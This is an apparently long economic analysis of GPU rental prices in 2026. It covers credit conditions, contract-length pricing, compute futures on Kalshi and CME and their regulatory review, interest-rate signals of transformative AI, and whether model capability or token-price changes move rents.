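Tight credit can raise rents in two ways. Neoclouds that can't borrow don't build, so fewer GPUs come up for rent a year or so later. And companies that had planned to buy their own chips rent instead, which raises rents almost at once. ZeroHedge proposed the second effect in November 2026, when it argued that lenders were lending less against chips.

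There is good evidence that credit tightened in the autumn. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the safest data-centre bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% by mid-November. Investors wanted 15% to 16% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds by early November, up from about 10% in July, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). CoreWeave then said it wouldn't sell more of these bonds at those rates through 2027 and planned a loan tied to customer contracts instead, at 7% to 7.5%. Even borrowers with a hyperscaler's guarantee faced stricter terms, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026).

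But rents had begun to rise long before this:

| Period | Credit | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Borrowers ask for more than the full cost of projects | H100 close to its low |
| January–May 2026 | Banks move into GPU lending | One-year H100 price up 38% between October and March |
| July 2026 | CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 10% | Weak month |
| October to early November 2026 | The same bonds yield 15–16% | B300 and H200 reach their peaks |
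| Late November 2026 | Still tight | B300 down 24% from mid-October |

Proximo's *Crypto lenders and commercial banks move into GPUs* (2026) reports that banks were taking the safest business from private lenders in the spring. Before the autumn, lenders also do not seem to have reduced how much they would lend against chips. They would lend roughly 70% of the servers' cost in 2023 and 70% to 80% in July 2026, at least to neoclouds with strong tenants.

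Second-hand GPU prices help separate the two explanations. If more people want to use GPUs, both rents and resale prices should rise. If credit tightens, rents should rise while resale prices fall or lag, because a buyer who pays more interest will pay less for the same future rent. A chip that will earn $10,000 a year for four years is worth about $33,900 to a buyer who borrows at 7% and $28,500 to one who borrows at 15%.

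Resale prices were at a record in March 2026, after the steepest part of the H100's rise. An index of used GPU prices from Barkr (2026) stood at 118.2, with July 2024 as 100. Newer chips probably account for the increase, since V100s were losing most of their value over much the same period. Demand explains these record prices much better than a credit squeeze does. ZeroHedge's explanation is more plausible for September and October, when rents and borrowing costs both rose sharply, and resale prices for those months would be a good test of it.

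Interest costs are also too small to explain the rise. The increase in CoreWeave's bond yield from 10% to 15% would add only about 20 cents an hour to the H100's break-even price, even if the owner borrowed the full cost of the chip at those rates. The one-year H100 price had already risen 65 cents between October 2025 and March 2026.

A stronger version of the credit argument is that lenders were too selective all year. According to Nishball and colleagues, they funded almost nothing except clusters with five-year contracts from hyperscalers. That would explain why so few short contracts were on offer. In July a GB300 rented for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year contract. Some of that gap is normal, since a provider that expects prices to fall wants a higher rate for the first year, but a shortage of short contracts would also widen it.

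If that is right, short-term rents should have fallen once someone financed GPUs without five-year tenants. SpaceX did this with its own credit, and Nvidia did it for smaller clouds with its guarantees. The price of short contracts dropped in November. Demand explains why rents rose in general in 2026, and selective lending probably explains a good part of why short rentals became so much more expensive than long ones.

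### Rising rents and falling shares

In the spring of 2026, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near their lows for the previous 6 to 12 months, even though GPU rents were rising fast. This puzzled SemiAnalysis, which thought investors were fixated on an eventual glut.

Long contracts fix the rent, which limits how much a neocloud gains when rents rise. If a tenth of its GPUs come off contract in a year and rents have risen 40%, its revenue goes up by only 4%. SemiAnalysis expected the gains to go to companies with short contracts, many H100s or new capacity about to open. Long contracts may be part of the reason CoreWeave's shares fell on 17 September, when news of higher rates lifted Nebius and IREN.

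Meanwhile, higher memory prices had made servers more expensive. A neocloud that had agreed a rent before ordering the equipment could lose much of its profit unless the contract let it pass the increase on to the customer. Faster growth also meant borrowing more and issuing more shares. CoreWeave raised $4.2 billion in the third quarter from notes that investors can convert into stock, and set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares.

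Shareholders were also thinking about rents several years ahead, when current contracts and some current loans end. High rents in 2026 might even have worried them, since high rents encourage everyone to build more capacity. By October, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, the question was how many young AI clouds the market could support.

Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius each fell 11% on 24 November, the day SemiAnalysis reported that prices were cooling. Other AI stocks fell too, so lower rents weren't the only reason. CoreWeave's existing contracts protect it from a fall in rents for several years, but lower rents can still reduce how much it can borrow for new GPUs. In the earlier example, a 15% fall in rent cut the amount a neocloud could borrow for its next GPU by about a quarter.

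## What contract lengths and forward prices say about expectations

Neocloud shareholders and lenders care most about what GPUs will rent for in 2028 and 2029, but they can learn little about that from an hourly price. If everyone became convinced tonight that AI would transform the economy in 2028, the hourly price would have little reason to change tomorrow, because computing jobs would be worth the same and owners would have the same number of GPUs to rent out.

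The news would affect tomorrow's price only indirectly, for example if customers began hoarding GPUs, but it should directly affect what people will agree today to pay for GPU-hours in 2028. Long rental contracts and forward prices both contain that kind of information, along with much else.

### Prices by contract length

A fixed-term contract usually has one hourly rate for the whole term, roughly the average of the rents both sides expect over that time. If they expect a GPU to rent for $6.00 an hour in the first year, $4.00 in the second and $2.00 in the third, a one-year contract should cost $6.00 an hour, a two-year contract $5.00 and a three-year contract $4.00. Prices that fall with contract length suggest people expect rents to fall, and prices that rise suggest they expect a worse shortage.

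Sarı's index supplies the first row of this table and SemiAnalysis the other two:

| Chip and date | Shorter rental | Longer rental |
|---|---|---|
| B300, November 2026 | $9.32 on demand | $5.02 reserved |
| GB300, July 2026 | $6.75 for one year | about $4.00 for six years |
| H100, March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 for one year | up to $2.40 for two or three years |

The B300 rents for $9.32 an hour on demand, almost twice its reserved rate of $5.02. This gap can exist without anyone expecting rents to halve, because an on-demand GPU sits idle between customers. If customers rent it 54% of the time, it brings in as much money as a reserved one.

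The GB300 prices are more informative. If the first year costs $6.75 and all six average $4.00, the last five must average $3.45. If the rent falls by the same percentage every year, it must fall about 22% a year, reaching $2.00 in the sixth. That is a steep decline, but it could happen without a collapse in AI, because Nvidia will probably have released at least two better generations by then. Six-year tenants also have better credit, which explains some of the discount.

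Longer contracts hardly lowered the H100's rental price, so the AI labs that signed for two or three years presumably didn't expect Blackwell chips to make it worthless by 2028. But moving a working system to new chips is expensive, so some labs may have been paying to avoid the move.

*Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different* (Smalera, July 2026) reported that one-year reserved prices had risen about 38% in six months while listed spot prices had fallen about 28%. Customers seem to have been paying more to avoid a shortage that hadn't yet reached the hourly market. But *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reported that the H100 rent implied by bets on the prediction market Kalshi rose from about $1.70 in March to about $2.75 in August. The fall in listed prices may have more to do with which listings the index counted.

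Contract prices reflect expectations, which can be badly wrong. An owner who leased out an H100 in October 2025 for one year could have charged 38% more five months later.

A contract's stated length can also mislead. Google's three-year deal with SpaceX lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, so its price belongs near the short end of the curve. A customer who pays years in advance also has to consider whether the neocloud will survive. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) prices this risk by treating a contract as a claim on something that goes out of date and that the seller may fail to deliver. If a customer expects a rent of $4.00 in the third year but sees a 10% chance that the provider will have gone bust by then, with no refund, it should prepay at most $3.60. An outsider might mistake the lower price for a forecast of falling rents. Spreading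 contracts over several neoclouds only partly reduces this risk, because one funding or regulatory shock can bring down a whole group of them (*Pricing Portfolios of Compute Capacity Contracts*, 2026).

The largest AI computing contracts have no published hourly rate. Smalera lists OpenAI's commitments of $38 billion over seven years to Amazon and more than $300 billion over five years to Oracle. These contracts show that OpenAI expected to need an enormous amount of computing when it signed them, but not whether it still expects to, because it owes the money either way.

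### Forward prices for something nobody can store

A forward price fixes today what a buyer will pay for later delivery. Gold's forward price is mostly today's price plus the cost of borrowing and storage. Suppose an ounce costs $4,000, borrowing costs 5% a year and storage costs $20. If the one-year forward price were $4,500, a trader could borrow $4,000, buy an ounce, store it and agree to sell it at that price. A year later the trader would collect $4,500, repay $4,200 and keep $280 after storage, with almost no risk. Traders would repeat this until the forward price dropped to about $4,220. Gold's forward price is therefore very weak evidence of what people expect gold to cost later.

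Nobody can do this with GPU-hours, because an hour that goes unused on Tuesday is gone by Wednesday. The forward price can be far above or below today's price, and it has two parts:

**forward price = expected later price + payment for risk**

The payment can be positive or negative. A neocloud that expects to get $3.00 an hour next year might lock in $2.80 now, to be sure of repaying its loan. A chatbot company with the same forecast might agree to pay $3.30, because it would go bankrupt if rents doubled. The group more eager to avoid risk moves the forward price away from the expected price, and outsiders can't see by how much.

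Electricity has the same problem. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, cites it as a precedent in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) because users have to consume power as producers generate it. In 2002 the economists Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon worked out how the risk payment should behave in power markets. The forward price is above the expected price when price spikes are likely, because buyers pay extra to avoid them, and tends to be below it when demand is low and spikes are unlikely.

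杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* cites a recent study which concluded that the usual arbitrage formula doesn't carry over to compute, because nobody can store it. That study is very likely Bandi (2026), *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, which cites Bessembinder and Lemmon. In passages that the CFTC quotes, Bandi argues that the price of compute contains information about both the supply side of the AI economy (the cost of chips, energy and data centres) and the demand side (the value of the work that the chips do). Bandi thinks compute futures would allow markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". By the same argument, a change in the forward price doesn't show which side the information came from.

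Present and future rents are also linked in looser ways. A company that expects high rents next year can buy chips now and rent them out then, so distant forward prices shouldn't stay far above the cost of adding capacity, which for a new H100 was about $2.22 an hour at 12% interest. Customers who aren't in a hurry can also wait for a cheaper month. But buying 1,000 Blackwells in mid-2026 meant waiting 12 to 15 months, so new purchases did nothing to limit forward prices for the following year.

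A forward curve can fall because traders expect a shortage to end. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) simulates token prices that drift back towards a long-run level, which itself declines as technology improves, with occasional sudden jumps. Suppose GPU rents behave similarly, and a shortage has pushed them from a normal level of $2.00 to $4.00. If the logarithmic gap halves every year and the long-run level stays at $2.00, the expected rent is $2.83 after one year, $2.38 after two and $2.18 after three. Rents would fall by almost half over the three years, even if demand for AI grew throughout.

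### The markets that exist

Silicon Data launched a forward curve for GPU rents in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *CME Group and Silicon Data to launch AI compute futures market* (2026). It covers the H100, B200 and A100, and runs up to 36 months ahead. Other companies have built, or want to build, markets where people can trade:

| Market | Chips | Settles on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
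| Kalshi | Five chips, with curves for the B200, H200 and A100 | Ornn's index | Trading, with curves since July 2026 |
| Polymarket | Three chips | Ornn's index | Trading |
| CME | H100 and B200 | Silicon Data's indices | Planned for 5 October 2026, delayed by CFTC review |
| Nodal Exchange | Hopper and Blackwell | Compute Desk's index | Announced 3 September 2026, seeking approval in mid-November |

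Kalshi sells contracts on yes-or-no questions. On 6 August a contract that would pay $1 if the H200's average rent for the month was above $5.00 cost 30 cents, according to Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*. That implies a chance of about 30%. Several such contracts together give a forecast. Suppose, with invented prices, that "above $4.00" had cost 90 cents and "above $6.00" had cost 5 cents. The chances would then be 10% for a rent below $4.00, 60% for $4.00 to $5.00, 25% for $5.00 to $6.00 and 5% for anything higher. Using $3.50, $4.50, $5.50 and $6.50 as typical rents for the four ranges gives

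0.10 × $3.50 + 0.60 × $4.50 + 0.25 × $5.50 + 0.05 × $6.50 = $4.75

Kalshi joins forecasts for successive weeks and months into a curve that runs for up to a year. According to Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026), it uses only its own trading activity, so the curve's quality depends on that trading.

There has been little trading in GPU contracts on prediction markets. By 27 July, trading had totaled $4.4 million on Kalshi and $285,000 on Polymarket, according to figures Roberts takes from the research firm Allium. Kalshi had about 517,000 contracts open, which at $1 each could pay out at most roughly a month's rent for 115 B200s. Bandi estimates that the computing power installed by the end of 2025 was worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

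Allium also found that Kalshi's prices were typically about 10% off the final result two days before a contract closed. That is a large error for a contract on a monthly average, because almost all of the month's prices are known by then.

Traders in these markets mostly expected little change. Kalshi's July report suggested that rents would stay fairly constant over the following year. On 17 August the B200 rented for $6.17 on Ornn's index and the H200 for $4.99. Polymarket traders gave the B200 a 65% chance of ending the year below $6.00 and only a 5% chance of ending it below $3.50. They gave the H200 a 60% chance of ending the year below $5.00.

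By late November the B200 cost about 50% more than in August, and the H200 was at $6.53 even after a fall. The more likely outcomes on Polymarket would now require the B200 to drop by about a third in December and the H200 by almost a quarter. The odds weren't necessarily wrong, since events with a 35% chance often happen, but anyone who relied on these markets in August would have been unprepared for the autumn.

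### Futures and the regulator

A futures contract is a standardised forward contract that people trade on an exchange. CME Group planned one for each of the next 36 months. The contracts would settle in cash, so no GPU would change hands. A start-up that rents 100 H100s could buy 100 contracts for a given month, each covering 730 GPU-hours, at $3.00 per GPU-hour. If the index settled at $3.60, the start-up would receive 60 cents on each of 73,000 GPU-hours, or $43,800, which would roughly cover the rise in its rent.

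The contracts would settle on neoclouds' on-demand prices, according to CME Group's *Compute Futures*. The price of the 36-month contract would therefore be a forecast of what neoclouds will charge small customers by the hour in three years. Those customers account for little AI spending, so the contract would be a limited guide to it, although CME Group (2026) says the contracts will provide "a window into future AI spending".

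CME couldn't start trading compute futures until the CFTC finished its review. Eight days after CME announced its launch date, the regulator instead opened a public consultation. Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, complained about the long review when Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* then reported that CME wouldn't have approval by early October. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (dates from EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*).

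In late October, Duffy was hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). The consultation drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On 18 November, exchanges including Nodal and Architect were still seeking permission for their own contracts (Srinivasan 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

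The CFTC worries mainly that someone could manipulate the settlement price, particularly if the index uses sellers' posted rates. Suppose a neocloud's listings make up 10% of an index and it owns 5,000 contracts. If it raises its posted price by $1.00 just before settlement, the index rises 10 cents and its contracts gain $365,000. The higher price costs it very little if its GPUs are already rented out. CF Benchmarks' filter against sudden price changes, or a rule that only completed deals count, would make this harder.

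The market may also fail to attract enough traders. Roberts recalls that an attempt to create California almond futures collapsed because the industry couldn't agree on a standard product and too few speculators took part. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, expects compute futures to succeed on the big exchanges and through banks rather than on Kalshi, which he thinks lacks the capital to handle large trades safely. Kalshi says it isn't trying to compete in every part of the market.

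### One fall with two causes

Armani treats a sustained fall in Kalshi's GPU prices as the first sign of oversupply. But an H100's forward price should also fall when people expect a better chip. In the table, all the prices are invented and apply to rentals a year from now. At first, people expect a Rubin GPU to do eight times the work of an H100:

| What people expect | H100 | Rubin | Rubin price ÷ H100 price |
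|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3.00 | $24.00 | 8 |
| Rubin does 16 times the work of an H100 | $1.50 | $24.00 | 16 |
| Demand for AI halves | $1.50 | $12.00 | 8 |
| Both | $0.75 | $12.00 | 16 |

The H100's price is the same in the second and third rows, but Rubin's price distinguishes them. When Rubin improves, its own price holds up and the H100's falls because customers can switch to Rubin. When demand halves, both prices halve. In the last row, the ratio has doubled and Rubin's price has halved, so Rubin's improvement and the drop in demand have each halved the H100's price.

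The example assumes that demand for tokens has an elasticity of 1, so a more productive chip earns the same rent. If the elasticity were 0.5 and most GPUs for rent were Rubins, the improvement in the Rubin would by itself cut the Rubin's rent to $12.00 and the H100's to $0.75. These prices would match the last row even though demand for AI had not fallen. A large increase in the supply of Rubins could also look like a fall in demand, because it would lower both prices by the same proportion.

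The comparison also has to include the newest chip. CME's contracts cover only the H100 and B200. Once Rubins are easy to rent, both will be old chips, and Rubin could push their prices down together, much as a slump would. A contract that counted every chip as a fixed number of H100s would be worse still, because it would fix the ratio between chips, which is the useful part. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a unit of this sort, with preset coefficients for converting one chip into another.

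Better software is harder to spot because it can speed up both chips equally, but forward prices for tokens would help. *AI Token Futures Market* links the gap between token and GPU futures to software efficiency, and the Hyperliquid Policy Center, a cryptocurrency lobby group, asked the CFTC in October to allow contracts on token prices. Suppose Rubin's forward rent falls from $24.00 to $12.00. If the forward price of a million tokens is $0.25, traders expect a Rubin to produce 48 million tokens an hour, and if it is $0.125, they expect 96 million. In the second case, cheaper computing may be enough to explain the lower rent.

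### Would interest rates be a better guide?

In 2023 Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many investors held either belief, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A simplified version of the rule is

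real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. With 1% for impatience, a γ of 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 20%, the rate is 21%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it is 8%. Long-term real rates were nowhere near these higher figures, so the three concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI in the next few decades.

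The argument has an advantage over one based on GPU prices, because good and bad outcomes push the rate in the same direction. Transformative AI could raise the H100's rent if the chip could do a skilled worker's job, or lower it if AI helped make much better chips plentiful.

It has drawn several objections, which apply to compute to different degrees. One is that rates needn't stay high. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models a boom in which optimism first raises the real rate, because investors put off spending to pay for new equipment. If the boom lasts long enough, the economy ends up with more capital, higher wages and a lower real rate than before. A low long-term rate could therefore be consistent with AI that succeeds. The same objection applies to compute, since a successful boom would also leave behind many GPUs, which could lower rents in the long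 run.

Economists also disagree about how AI would affect growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) cite some who expect a dramatic acceleration and others who expect widespread adoption to slow the economy. Even if total growth soared, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Who receives the gains matters much less for compute prices, because a company pays the same rent for a GPU whether the profits go to workers or shareholders.

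Betting on the rule might also take years to pay off. If long-term real yields rose from 2% to 5%, a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose 58% of its value. An investor who was sure of transformative AI could therefore make a large profit by betting against such bonds, but no one could collect it after an extinction. Compute contracts settle within three years at most, so traders find out fairly soon who was right. But their prices can be easier to distort. A few believers with a million dollars could have moved Kalshi's GPU prices in July, but could hardly move the much larger bond market.

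Bonds extend much further into the future than CME's contracts, which are listed only 36 months ahead. An investor who expects transformative AI in 2035 can bet on it with a 30-year bond but not with one of these contracts.

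## Do rental prices move when models improve?

Long-dated futures and 30-year bonds are bets on future AI. A more common claim, about existing AI, is that when models improve, GPUs earn more and rents go up. We now have almost four years of records on both models and rents, which is enough for a first check.

### Capability and the H100's price

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the California non-profit rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can do. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them, then gives the model six tries at each task. It fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the length at which the model succeeds half the time is its time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take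 a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows this score and the time horizon beside SemiAnalysis's midpoint price for a one-year H100 contract. The time horizons come from METR (2026) and a later update, and the index scores come from Epoch AI and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The last price comes from an hourly index of neocloud prices because the contract series stops in April.

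| Period | Time horizon of a leading model | Top index score | H100 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 3.6 minutes (GPT-4) | – | $2.98 |
| Spring 2024 | about 5 minutes (GPT-4o) | – | $2.35 |
| Late 2024 | – | 143 (o1) | $2.00 |
| Spring 2025 | 2.0 hours (o3) | 147 (o3) | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | – | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | $1.78 |
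| April 2026 | probably over 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | – | $2.40 |
| September 2026 | – | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | $2.64 (hourly) |

Renting an H100 cost $2.35 an hour in spring 2024, when GPT-4o could do tasks that take a person about five minutes, and $2.35 again in March 2026, when Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person more than five hours.

Between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, the rent fell 43% while the time horizon grew about 60-fold. From then to April 2026, the rent rose 41% and the horizon more than quadrupled. Capability rose in both periods, so it can't by itself explain why the rent fell in one and rose in the other.

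The speed of progress doesn't explain the turn in rental prices either. Epoch AI found that the top index score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but the H100's rental price kept falling for another 18 months.

Rental prices could still respond to better models if usefulness jumps while scores rise smoothly. A coding agent that gets half of a long job right may waste more of its user's time than it saves, while a slightly better one may be worth running all day. Nishball and colleagues date the jump to December 2025, when in their view AI agents began to work properly. By May 2026 their own firm, SemiAnalysis, was spending about 30% as much on tokens as on staff. The H100's rental price began to rise sharply a few weeks after December, which fits their account. But the price of computer memory was also climbing steeply that winter, and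 we can't separate the effects of the two from a single turning point.

METR's scale may also exaggerate how much models improved while rents were falling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A good part of the 60-fold growth was in this easier range, so more of the real improvement may have come just before rents recovered than METR's scale indicates.

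The most recent figures are the least certain. Opus 4.5's time horizon could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 hours, and METR warns that the tasks it uses can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This makes it harder to compare rental prices with capability carefully, while more people want such comparisons.

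### Price jumps and new models

Yearly figures could hide a short-term effect. In April 2026, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz marked model release dates on a chart of Ornn's B200 price. He found that every major release since September 2025 came before or at the same time as a price jump. He concluded that new models need new chips, though he acknowledged that the match wasn't perfect and that supply also mattered.

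New models come out so often that a price jump is likely to come soon after a release even if releases have no effect on prices. METR's log lists 14 new models between the end of September 2025 and early May 2026, including three it hadn't yet measured, or about one every 16 days. If releases fell at random at that rate, any given day would have a 59% chance of being within two weeks after a release and an 83% chance of being within four weeks. A chart with five price jumps would have about a 40% chance of showing a release in the four weeks before each jump.

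Narrowing the list to models that took the lead doesn't help much. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The leader can also be unclear. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in the autumn of 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering, 167 to 164, and coding agents use many tokens.

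The timing of the two releases that matter most to Tunguz's argument also matches the price changes poorly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, when the B200's price had already more than doubled since early March. GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February, and the price of a Blackwell seems to have fallen over the next few weeks.

Tunguz predicted that the B200 would stay above $5.00 over the summer, and in mid-August it was at $6.17. But anyone who expected the shortage to last would have made the same forecast, whatever they thought of the models.

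### What a proper test would take

An event study measures how a price moves around a particular kind of event, compared with how it would have moved otherwise. To run one on GPU rental prices, a researcher would have to choose which model releases to study before looking at the prices. A rule such as "every model that takes first place on Epoch's index" would work, and it would include releases after which prices didn't move. The researcher would also need daily prices for a fixed set of chips and sellers, taken from completed deals because a posted price can stay flat for months and then jump.

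It is hard to estimate how the price would have moved without the release, because a better model may raise demand for nearly every GPU, leaving no unaffected chips to use as a control. One partial solution is to compare chips that a new model should affect differently. If big models need Blackwell's extra memory, the release of one should raise the B200's price relative to the H100's. Another is to repeat the analysis on randomly chosen dates. If the estimated effects on those dates are just as large, the analysis has not shown that releases move prices.

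Release dates are also a problem, because some of a model's effect on rents may come before its release. A lab uses huge numbers of GPUs to train and test a model before anyone outside sees it, and cloud companies that expect a launch may reserve capacity early. The best event to study would be one that nobody could have predicted and that had nothing to do with the supply of GPUs, such as a court ordering a lab to withdraw a popular model overnight.

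Even a well-designed study might miss a modest effect. Suppose the B200's price typically moves by 20% over four weeks for unrelated reasons, and a new leading model adds 5%. A study would need about 125 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. At one new leader every seven weeks, that would take almost 17 years. An effect of 15% would need only about 14 releases, or roughly two years, so a study should already be able to detect a large effect, though Tunguz's chart can't show an effect of either size.

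### DeepSeek and the price of efficiency

DeepSeek released R1, its cheap open model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that point. Investors reasoned that if models needed fewer chips to produce the same answers, Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

Rents hardly changed. The one-year H100 price fell 2.5% over the quarter, to $1.95. It had been falling by about 8% a quarter between spring and late 2024, so the decline slowed after R1. At the end of January, SemiAnalysis reported that Amazon's H100 prices had risen in many regions since DeepSeek released its latest models. Nvidia's shares recovered most of their loss within about a month.

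The formula linking efficiency to price illustrates what investors feared. If R1's methods had doubled the number of tokens each GPU produced, the H100's rent would have halved to about $1.00 with a demand elasticity of 0.5, or risen to about $2.80 with an elasticity of 2. Assuming the same doubling, the actual price of $1.95 implies an elasticity just below 1.

That estimate wrongly assumes that R1 changed the whole market and that nothing else happened that quarter. R1 probably pushed demand in both directions. Some companies gave up on training their own models, which freed GPUs, while others rented GPUs to run R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The survey is also too coarse to show week-to-week changes. The episode is decent evidence that a famous gain in efficiency doesn't have to crash rents within a few months, but we can infer little from it about the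 long run.

R1 was also less of a one-off than the stock market's reaction suggests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked what it cost to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and the paper estimates that better algorithms alone contributed about a factor of three. Epoch AI has since found that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology (reported in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Over roughly the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the H100's rent fell by only about 28% in total, so cheaper GPU time can explain only a small part of the drop.

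The same study found that while each level of performance got cheaper, running the best available model got 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the newest models are bigger and reason for longer. On one set of hard science questions, higher spending accounted for roughly half of the measured progress. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of puzzles, enough to rent an H100 for two months at that spring's price.

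A better model may do an old task with less computing, which frees GPUs, at least until people find more work for them. It may also do new tasks that take far more computing, which uses up GPUs. Capability scores rise in both cases, which is one reason to expect them to be only loosely connected to rental prices.

### Token prices fall while rents rise

Between late August and late November 2026, the B200's rental price rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to a chart that Parekh published. He reads this divergence as short-term evidence for the Jevons paradox.

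In the small model used earlier, a token costs the rent divided by the tokens a GPU produces per hour. For the rent to rise 48% while the token price falls 49%, each GPU would have to produce 2.9 times as many tokens as in August:

1.48 ÷ 0.51 = 2.9

By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, that is nearly a year of algorithmic progress in three months. New hardware could have supplied some of it, but probably not most, so the price of Anthropic's tokens must have fallen for other reasons as well.

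**A price war** is one of them. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and to OpenAI and Anthropic undercutting each other. Anthropic had room to cut its prices. If computing took 30% of its revenue in August, its rents stayed fixed, and its chips became 32% more productive over the three months (equivalent to threefold progress a year), halving its prices would have raised computing's share to about 45%. Its gross margin would have fallen from 70% to 55%, a large drop but still profitable.

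**A change in what customers buy** can also lower the average price without any cut to the price list. When a coding agent rereads the same files at each step, Anthropic charges it a much lower rate for the stored text. For Opus 4.7 the rate is $0.50 per million stored tokens, against $5 for fresh input and $25 for output. SemiAnalysis's own agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write. At that ratio, ignoring the charge for storing text in the first place, the average price works out as follows:

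| Share of input that comes from storage | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 70% | $1.93 |
| 90% | $1.03 |
| 95% | $0.81 |

The average price is 47% lower in the second row than in the first, though no customer has received a discount. Averages can also rise when list prices fall. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, and Nishball and colleagues found that its average revenue per token still rose because so many customers switched to Opus from the cheaper Sonnet.

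Elasticity estimates have the same trouble. The next table takes the first and third rows from a JPMorgan report on OpenRouter traffic that 华尔街见闻 summarised in September. The second comes from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The last column is the elasticity that would explain each change if price were the only thing driving use:

| Period | Paid tokens | Average price | Implied elasticity |
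|---|---|---|---|
| August to September 2026 | +71% | −25% | 1.9 |
| October to November 2026 | +79% | −39% | 1.2 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 30-fold | −55% | 4.3 |

All three elasticities are above 1, which fits Parekh's reading. But people were also adopting AI quickly for other reasons, which inflates every figure, especially the yearly one. If token use would have grown 20% in November at unchanged prices, that month's elasticity drops from 1.2 to 0.8, and below 1, efficiency lowers rents instead of raising them.

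Cheap tokens also take less computing. Two small open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, supplied about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in September, so a 71% rise in tokens could mean a much smaller rise in GPU-hours. Rents that month suggest that GPU-hours did rise much less than tokens. On the neocloud index that JPMorgan used, H100 rents fell 2.6% and A100 rents fell 2.8%, while B200 rents rose only 1.3%.

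Most of the B200's rise must have come after September, when borrowing costs were also rising sharply. Memory prices are a weaker explanation for this period than for the spring. The spot price of a standard server memory chip was seven times its level of a year earlier, but it fell about 1% in September after five months of increases. Server makers may, however, have passed on the earlier increases late.

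Spending on tokens grew 40% in October but only 8% in November, according to EconoTimes. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, since a fairly cheap model could now do much of their work. If paying customers were holding back while rents rose, something else must have helped push rents up, perhaps labs' own research or too few GPUs reaching the open market.

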